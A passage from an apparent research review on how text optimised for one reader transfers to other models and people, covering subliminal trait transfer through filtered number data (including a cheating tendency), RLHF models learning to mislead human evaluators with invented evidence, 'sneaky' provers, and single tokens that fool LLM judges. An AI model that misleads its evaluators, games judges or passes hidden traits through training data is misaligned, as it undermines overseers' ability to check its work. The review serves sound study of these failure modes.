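Compression may make an artifact more dependent on its reader. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut the worked example in a prompt to the minimum one model needed, then gave it to five others. Examples cut for Gemma 2 9B still gave the other models an average accuracy of 96.7%. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the search cut some examples further, and these worked less well on other models. The temperature change may have contributed to this, but length could plausibly matter too, because a long text can make the same point in several ways,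 and a reader that misses one may catch another. If a length penalty removes everything a particular reader doesn't need, the resulting summary may be accurate but suit only that reader.

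## What only related models pick up from explanations and training data

The prompts and patches described so far came from searches guided by a reader's score. Models also write a lot of text that nobody has tuned to a reader, such as the reasoning they produce before answering. Comparing how related and unrelated models respond to this text gives some idea of how much model-specific signal passes between models without such a search.

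### Putting one model's reasoning into another

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's chain leads other models to the same answer, using five open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They first had another model delete any sentence in the chain that stated the final answer. They then put the chain where a second model would normally write its own, and the second model answered.

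The main test used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which ask for a clinical value calculated from a patient's notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time at baseline, and up to 66% of the time when they shared a chain of thought. In a second test, models had to state the rule behind a few examples, and the similarity score for their answers rose from 54% to 62%.

At least three of the five models belong to the Qwen family, so some of this agreement is between related models. But GPT-OSS 20B, which is not a Qwen model, wrote some of the most helpful chains. The table shows accuracy on the clinical problems.

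| Chain given to the model | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| Its own | 14% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS's | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| OpenThinker's | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |

With GPT-OSS's reasoning chain, OpenThinker did about as well as GPT-OSS itself. OpenThinker's chain lowered the accuracy of the three stronger models almost to OpenThinker's level. The models evidently followed the reasoning they were given, whether or not it was right.

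Agreement is therefore a poor measure of correctness. Two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, which was at most 40% with any of the shared chains. If they agreed 66% of the time, they must have given the same wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

Deleting the final answer also doesn't guarantee that a reasoning chain conveys a method. The chain for a clinical calculation can still contain every intermediate result, so the reader model has only one sum left to do. Some models probably relied on the stated answer. Nemotron, the smallest model, scored 39% with GPT-OSS's complete chains and 26% without the final answers.

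Part of the effect was specific to the writer, since pairs of models agreed more when one of them had written the chain. One would expect this if the writer leaves out steps that it tends to fill in the same way each time.

### Removing one model's quirks

Pal and colleagues tried to make chains of thought less dependent on any single model by combining the output of several. Two models generated short sentences, and a third added whichever one it scored as least surprising. This repeated until the chain was complete. The combined chains raised agreement more than a single model's chain did.

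Accuracy hardly changed. The five models averaged 38% to 40% with the combined chains, compared with 37% to 39% with chains from the three strongest models. Choosing unsurprising sentences may remove one model's quirks, but it also favours any bias that the models share. The models that built the chains were also among the five that read them, so the higher agreement was not measured only on held-out readers.

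Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated reasoning chains from four sources, two of them combinations of models. Chains that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. Four sources are too few to establish a correlation, and the participants judged how clear the reasoning was without using it to solve anything. If the pattern holds, people may find a chain convincing for some of the same reasons that models follow it to a wrong answer.

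Reinforcement learning also made chains more influential. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on the clinical problems and gave their chains to the five readers. With chains from Llama 3.2 3B, agreement among the readers rose from 25% to 46%, and their accuracy rose from 25% to 44%. With chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but the readers' accuracy stayed at about 30%. So training a writer only on its own answers can make other models agree more without making them more accurate.

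### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can also help a reader predict what its author will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, each about a single encyclopedia passage. A model answered one question and explained its answer. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to the other question, with and without the explanation.

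Llama 3 8B's chains of thought raised the judge's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24.0 percentage points. When the same chains were used to predict two other models, the average gain was 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the information in the chains is about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

The reader was GPT-5-mini in both cases, and only the model being predicted changed, so the comparison does not test whether other readers could use the chains. It is also confounded, because some models are harder to predict than others. The full results allow a fairer comparison between different chains used to predict the same model.

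| Model being predicted | With Llama's chain | With Mistral's chain | With Qwen's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +24.0 | +19.0 | +22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +16.3 | +18.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +20.1 | +21.8 | +22.3 |

Each model's own chain was the best guide to that model, but it beat the average of the other two models' chains by only 1.3 to 3.1 points. Another model's chain gave about nine tenths of the gain.

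Much of that shared part may just be text from the passage. The judge prompt that Hong and Roth print contains the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a chain that quotes the passage gives the judge facts it would otherwise lack. Even a random sentence from the passage raised accuracy by about 4.5 points for Llama.

A judge can also predict a model well without learning anything about it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, on several datasets, judges scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. A judge can often predict an accurate model by giving the correct answer. Hong and Roth subtract the score the judge gets without an explanation, which removes this advantage, but a chain that helps the judge find the correct answer will still seem to explain any model that gets it right.

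*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) isolates the model-specific part better. The researchers kept the predicted model fixed and replaced its explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The readers were models from yet other families. They predicted the model's behavior better from its own explanations than from the replacements, even when the replacements came from stronger models. So an explanation can contain information about one particular model that unrelated readers can use. People can probably use some of it too, since Hong and Roth found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) that explanations improved both people's and models' predictions.

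In one check, Hong and Roth changed the reader, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and the gain from Llama's chains fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points. For another kind of explanation, which quoted the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer, the gain fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. Both judges were given the same quoted sentences, which were ordinary English and so unlikely to be triggers. But given these sentences, the two judges agreed only 40% of the time on whether the next question had an answer. The size of a gain can evidently depend heavily on a reader's tendencies, even when the text is plain and true.

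### Traits passed through unrelated numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through training data that has nothing to do with the trait. Here the artifact is the training set and the reader is the student.

In the standard experiment, researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers. They then train the student on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

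In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 number sequences generated by another copy. The trained copy named cats 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% afterwards, averaged over six runs. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points, so belonging to the same model family was not enough to produce the large increase.

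They also tried to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, a model from a different organisation. The table shows how often the student named each animal, with the rate before training in brackets.

| Teacher and student | Cats | Dogs | Tigers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

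Blank and colleagues conclude that there was no transfer in either direction. On this evidence, only a model with the same pretraining could use the signal.

Blank and colleagues' explanation uses steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that change its behaviour when researchers add them. One example is the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used to study suffixes. Blank and colleagues calculate the teacher's vector in the same way. They measure the teacher's average activity on requests to continue numbers when the instruction about cats comes first, then subtract its average activity when a neutral instruction comes first.

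Adding this vector makes Qwen fond of cats. It also slightly changes which numbers Qwen writes, in ways that depend on how Qwen's internals are arranged. Filtering removes anything recognisably about cats but leaves these changes in. A student with the same internals can imitate the changed numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats. An unrelated student can learn to imitate the same numbers, but through an internal change that has no particular connection with cats.

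Two results support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Steering OLMo with its own vectors for a set of traits also made it worse at predicting the numbers written by Qwen teachers with those traits. Soft prompts behaved similarly, working on fine-tuned versions of one Llama model but not on independently developed models. The vector doesn't explain the whole effect, however, because undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference but not all of it.

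### Whether unrelated models can learn the trait

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a weak effect across model families. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5 7B with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

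They ran each setting only once, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student showed the same gap. If the gap holds up, only one model and its copies can use most of the signal, though unrelated models can use a small part of it.

This is compatible with the failures between Qwen and OLMo, because Feng and colleagues used a different pair of models and 100 times as much data. They also showed how much the training method matters, even when teacher and student are the same model. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student that could update all its weights named cats 3% of the time, while a student that could update only a very small set of added weights named cats 87% of the time. When a transfer fails, the training may therefore be as much the cause as the signal.

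The choice of baseline could also have hidden a small transferred preference. Blank and colleagues compared each student in the cross-family test with the same model before training. All three of the Qwen student's rates fell, so training on numbers may itself make a model name these animals less often. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher would be a better control.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used such controls in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They worked with small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail, mostly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They trained thousands of students under many settings and measured the probability that each assigned to the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own matched control.

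| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Few students would beat every control by chance, so a share of 14% is unlikely to be noise. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, whereas chance alone would produce more than 229 only one time in twenty. Tang and colleagues conclude that teacher and student don't need to share starting weights, data order, pretraining data, size or architecture.

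Transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to be the same model, but the median effect was far larger when they were. The medians include only students that had already beaten every control. Shared starting weights also helped among the Pythia models, though they made no clear difference among versions of OLMo. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models came after long training that had damaged the student's general use of language. The controls had similar damage but didn't acquire the preference, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. Still, such large effects may be rare in normal use.

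The three studies agree that most of the signal in the number lists is model-specific, but they differ on whether unrelated models can use a small part of it or none.

### What an unrelated model might pick up

Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears, which is simpler than a pattern tied to one model's internals. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. They then built new lists by drawing every number at random in proportion to those counts, which removed any order or connection with the prompt. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced 5% to 36%.

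Any model could in principle learn that a teacher uses certain numbers unusually often, but it would come to like cats only if it linked those numbers with cats. Different models trained on similar text might share some of these links, which could explain weak transfer between model families. The experiment with random lists doesn't test this explanation because it used the same model as teacher and student.

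Transfer between model families is easier through ordinary prose, probably because the prose carries some of the meaning. Feng and colleagues examined answers from a teacher model told to favour Catholicism, after other researchers had filtered out every answer they could link to the subject. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A stricter judge rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words, compared with 2% of the others. In a single run with the smallest set of trainable weights, students trained on a new set of answers that had passed this judge named Catholicism about half as often. So researchers have to rule out faint hints in the wording before concluding that two models share a hidden sensitivity.

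Related models also have less of an advantage when the student learns from more than the teacher's chosen words. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Identical models then had no consistent advantage. But the probabilities can reveal a preference directly, because a teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a higher probability almost everywhere. In one version of the test, removing animal names from the calculation eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

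Transfer also depends on how well the student can learn such signals. In the same kind of training, teachers taken from very early in pretraining passed their preference to later versions of the model. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost none of them to the early version. The early model couldn't yet learn from the later teachers' signals, so the second result alone could make those signals look private.

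### Skills in text that never mentions them

Besides passing on a preference for cats, subliminal learning can improve performance on a task. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words. They then had this teacher answer ordinary instructions, removed everything related to counting or spelling, and trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 answers. The second copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a control run, training on answers from a model that had not been taught to count left accuracy at 26.6%.

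A large gain on new questions usually suggests that an artifact conveyed information, and in a statistical sense these answers did, because the student couldn't have improved at counting letters without receiving something related to the skill. But a person could read all 11,000 answers and learn nothing about how to do it. Dubiński and colleagues tested only students built on the same model as the teacher, so it is unknown whether an unrelated model would have improved at all. They also report that in the original study, a preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

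The counting skill was harder to reduce to a single steering vector than a preference for an animal. The best vector the researchers could find raised counting accuracy to 48.8%, but it produced no correct answers for counts higher than any in the teacher's training, while the student got 11.1% of those right. Harmful tendencies can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a teacher steered to cheat at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

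All of these students updated their weights, whereas a frozen reader only has the text it is given. The results therefore apply most directly to a writer that produces a training set, like the teacher that Cetin and colleagues rewarded for its explanations. If such a writer shares a base model with its student, part of the student's gain may be unavailable to other model families trained on the same text, even if nobody rewarded the writer for producing that part.

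## Whether people respond to the same cues

As held-out readers, people are a stricter test than another model family, because they share neither a design nor a training set with the writer. Their responses also test the features account, since Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to humans. If people respond to the changes that fool networks, either that description is too strong or the changes contain something besides non-robust features.

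### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, then showed the photographs to 38 people. They added a layer to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupted further processing. The viewer then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel changed by at most 32 of 255 levels, a visible change that rarely affects what people call the picture when they can look for longer.

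Any damage to a briefly shown picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps the amount and kind of noise the same but moves it away from the parts of the picture it was made for. On two networks that weren't used to find the perturbations, the originals worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

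Each viewer sorted images for up to three pairs of classes, which gave 91 sets of results. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the attack than with the flipped perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reported what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), and estimated that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped perturbation.

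Elsayed and colleagues also tested people with only wrong answers to choose from. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and offer only "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the image had been altered towards significantly more than half the time. General damage to the image can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear only when people answered quickly.

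The flipped control doesn't rule out a more mundane explanation for the rise in errors. A perturbation made for a cat's face may just cover the face, while the flipped version covers something less important. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. They accept that some of the original effect could come from hiding useful parts of the picture.

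### Tiny changes and unlimited time

To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture, side by side, for as long as they liked. One copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, they asked which picture was more cat-like, and in others, which was more truck-like. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would give the same answer to both questions and be right half the time.

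About 390 people took part, and on average they favoured the same version as the networks. Even a change of at most 2 levels per pixel had a reliable but very small effect. People agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used.

The result doesn't show that these people understood the perturbation. They slightly favoured one of two strange omelette images and probably couldn't have said why. The result also doesn't prove that they used non-robust features. A small perturbation also shifts robust features a little, as Goh showed with the relabelled training sets, so people may have noticed a faint trace of an ordinary cat.

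Other studies show how easily an experiment's design can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people guessed which label a network had given to an altered picture. When the attack changed only about 2% of the pixels, near the border, 87% of participants did better than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this kind of agreement to educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, when people have few answers to choose from. After the researchers controlled for such guesses and for the choice of images, agreement fell to near chance.

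### Why robust networks produce changes that people can see

The effect on people is far larger when the attacked network is robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest changes in the main comparison put the altered picture a straight-line distance of 30 from the original, or about 20 of 255 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart.

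Changes made with the ordinary network barely affected people. When the changes were made with a robust network, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of that animal, within the same distance limit, did not have this effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

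Adversarial training explains much of this. A network trained this way relies less on patterns that small changes can destroy, so a search has to raise the "dog" score mainly by adding features that survive such changes, such as the outline of a muzzle. People are also insensitive to tiny pixel changes, so the patterns the network still uses are more likely to be ones that people use.

Attacking many networks together should have a similar but weaker effect, because it favours changes that all of them respond to. Accurate networks probably all respond to visible parts of objects, because any good recogniser can use them. But ten networks trained on the same photographs can also all respond to cues that people don't use.

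The evidence is stronger for robustness than for the number of networks attacked. Gaziv and colleagues varied robustness and measured the effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues varied the number of networks only for an example picture, a cat that looked less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people seldom agreed with the label even when several networks confidently gave an image the same one.

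People's responses also depend on the type of network attacked. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks on a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbourhoods, with attacks on a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts directly. People tended to choose the altered picture from the self-attention network when asked which looked more like the target class. That network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and this difference correlated weakly (0.16) with people's preferences.

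It is debatable whether Gaziv and colleagues' pictures exploit human vision at all. If a robust network adds a recognisable muzzle to a photograph of a frog, a viewer who answers "dog" is responding to something now in the picture. These results are better evidence that people and robust networks share robust features than that people respond to brittle ones.

### Text that wins approval without being right

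Text can exploit people and still be readable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward meant to imitate human judgement. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Before and after training, people judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

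| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

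The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. Some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. Both the reward and the evaluators mainly checked simple cases, so training on the reward taught the model to exploit this weakness in the evaluators too. The same problem arises when a held-out reader model shares a flaw with the reader used in training.

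### How much the set-up contributed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. The training software cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The writer therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it because they never received the story. When the critics ran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

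They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so the missing text can't explain everything.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The programming result is therefore less in doubt, although the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and only ten students judged the programs. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour, but people still accepted more wrong answers. If anything, the critique makes the question-answering experiment a clearer example of reader exploitation, because a writer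 with almost no information about the answer could gain approval only by sounding right.

More recent work on persuasion supports the same conclusion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs, regardless of how, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account improved both conduct and persuasiveness, so exploiting readers was not the only way to persuade them.

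In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose particular answers, some of them false. In one analysis, flattery was the only strategy that predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times higher, even though it provides no evidence about which answer is correct. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else that accompanied it may explain the result.

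### Text written for a small model to check

Training against a model can also make text easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. A second model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing budget. The prover had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role.

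Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The helpful role calls for a correct answer and the sneaky role for an incorrect one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones, labelled as wrong, so a trick that had fooled one verifier was less likely to fool the next. In Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward stayed fixed while the model learned to exploit it.

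To see whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution. Training the prover only to be correct had made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training, but the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as when it was trained only to be correct.

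People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training progressed. This may mean that tricks developed against a small model carry over to people, but the evidence comes from a pilot with only ten judges. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. In the same pilot, solutions from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier became no easier to judge.

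A prover and verifier can also come to rely on cues that have nothing to do with mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had produced a solution, so a verifier could do well by recognising the helpful style without checking the reasoning. The styles became hard to distinguish in later rounds, but they stayed easy to tell apart under another reward that prioritised the role over being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues did not test that version on people.

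The verifier's size also mattered. The prover produced repetitive filler when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main runs, and accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers hadn't tuned the training for every size, so these limits are uncertain. Still, success with a small verifier evidently doesn't guarantee that people will find the text clear.

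*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for those of a single model trained for both jobs. The rewritten solutions tended to become shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

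### When people's accuracy rises

Approval is a poor measure of how much a text helps its readers, because Wen and colleagues' participants approved more often while judging less accurately. Readers' accuracy is a better measure, but it depends on the share of correct solutions they see. Suppose a writer is right on 80% of two-choice questions and always persuades its readers. They will also be right 80% of the time, even if they understand nothing, and this looks like a large gain over the 50% expected from guessing. If half the solutions they see are wrong, their accuracy falls to 50%.

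Kirchner and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions in this way and took both from the same prover, so people could not easily have judged well just by trusting the solutions or recognising their author. People's accuracy on the helpful solutions is therefore fairly strong evidence that the text contained something they could use to check the answer, though errors might have left superficial signs that people learned to notice. Wen and colleagues' results with students judging programs also show that a writer can exploit people's habits without having trained on those people's judgements.

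## What a transfer rate says about a gain in score

Models and people respond differently to the same text, so comparing their gains may help show where a writer's reward came from. Suppose researchers train a writer of pupil summaries against one model, then test its summaries of pupils it has never seen on four readers. The model used in training gains 24 points, another model from the same family gains 20, an unrelated model gains 14 and human teachers gain 6. These numbers are invented, but most transfer experiments suggest this order.

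### Splitting the gain

The simplest way to interpret the numbers is to subtract each gain from the next larger one:

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with people | 6 | 6 |
| Shared by models but not people | 14 − 6 | 8 |
| Shared only within the family | 20 − 14 | 6 |
| The trained reader's own | 24 − 20 | 4 |

The four gains would be measurements, but treating the differences between them as parts of one gain is an inference, and giving each part its own cause is a further one.

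The split assumes that all four readers can use the summary equally well and have equal room to improve. It also assumes that whatever helps the teachers helps every model by the same amount, and that whatever helps the unrelated model helps the whole family. Finally, it assumes that nothing in the text harms one reader while helping another.

Averages can hide a failure of these assumptions. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the summaries correct 6 of the teachers' answers and 14 of the unrelated model's. If the teachers' 6 questions are among the model's 14, then 8 points of the gain are shared by models alone. If the two sets don't overlap, the model's whole gain came from things in the text that didn't help the teachers. Researchers can check for overlap by comparing which questions were corrected. Chlenski and colleagues' finding that a new prompt shifted different models' confidence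 in largely unrelated ways is a reason to do so.

### Readers with unequal knowledge

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a trained writer on held-out readers. They trained small "advisor" models to write advice about each task for a frozen model, and rewarded the advisors based on the frozen model's result. They then gave the advice to models that had played no part in training. The translation task was from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, and its score measures overlap with a reference translation. For the coding task, the table shows the number of steps, so lower is better.

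| Task | Reader used in training | Newer model, same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation score | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 to 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 to 47.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 40.2 to 45.1 |
| Accuracy on tax returns | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% to 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% to 85.6% | – |
| Steps to fix a software issue | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 to 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 to 26.3 | GPT-5: 8.1 to 7.1 |

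Every held-out reader improved, which is good evidence that much of the advice was useful to more than one model. But the subtraction gives strange results on translation, where it assigns 11.1 of GPT-4o mini's 12.7 points to that model alone and −3.3 points to the family. Asawa and colleagues have a better explanation, that GPT-5 already had most of the information the advisor had learned to supply.

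One could try to correct for this by dividing each gain by the distance to a human expert's score of 51.6. GPT-4o mini then closes 69% of the gap, Claude 43% and GPT-5 30%. The differences shrink, but Claude, which comes from a different developer, still gains more than GPT-5, which is related to GPT-4o mini. The correction is rough because an expert's score isn't a true ceiling either.

On tax returns, the held-out model gained 18.4 points and the trained one 12.0, so the part of the gain specific to the trained reader would be −6.4 points. GPT-5.2, the held-out model, may be better at following advice. With only 25 test cases, the difference could also be partly chance. The advisor also saw each reader's first attempt before writing, so the two models didn't receive the same text. The experiment therefore tests whether a writer can help a new reader, rather than whether a fixed artifact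 can.

A large part of a gain can be specific to one reader model even when nobody has optimised the wording. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied passages that a search system gives a language model along with a question. They defined a passage's utility to a model as the gain it produces on a single question, and collected the existing passages with positive utility for each of four models. On questions people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B was right 36.2% of the time without a passage, 70.5% with passages picked by human annotators, and 80.3% with the passages collected for it.

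Each model did best with passages selected for it, less well with passages chosen by humans, and worst with passages selected for another model. Models from the same family also had more useful passages in common. These were ordinary passages, so a trigger is an unlikely explanation. By definition, a passage has no positive utility if the model already answers correctly without it, so a selection made for a model that can answer many questions unaided can leave out passages that another model needs. Zhang and colleagues also found that the human-picked passages a model could use tended to have wording that was more predictable to that model. Their results somewhat overstate the differences, because they selected and compared the passages on the same questions.

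So the 4 points in the invented example could reflect a trigger, a gap in one model's knowledge or a writing style that suits that model. The human teachers' small gain is similarly ambiguous, because they may have had too little time or may already have known the pupils' usual mistakes.

### A defect shared by many models

Even if all the assumptions hold, at least two explanations are possible for the 8 points that models share and people don't. The summaries may contain cues that predict pupils' answers but that people fail to notice, like the faint patterns in the relabelled photographs. Or the models may share a defect that the writer has found and that has nothing to do with pupils.

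Models do share defects of this kind. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and their model began to produce little more than openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. They tried ten such empty answers, such as a single space or a single colon, on judges from several developers. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted three of these answers on MATH, a set of school competition problems.

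| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| o1 | 6.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.6% | 23.8% | 32.2% |

A colon contains no information about any of the problems, so each of these acceptances is an error. The errors also aren't confined to one model family. Llama 3 70B was about as easy to fool as Qwen2.5 72B, while the smaller Qwen model was much harder. A writer trained against the large Qwen judge would seem to have found something that "transfers to an unrelated model", and the transfer would be real, but it would come from an error that both judges make.

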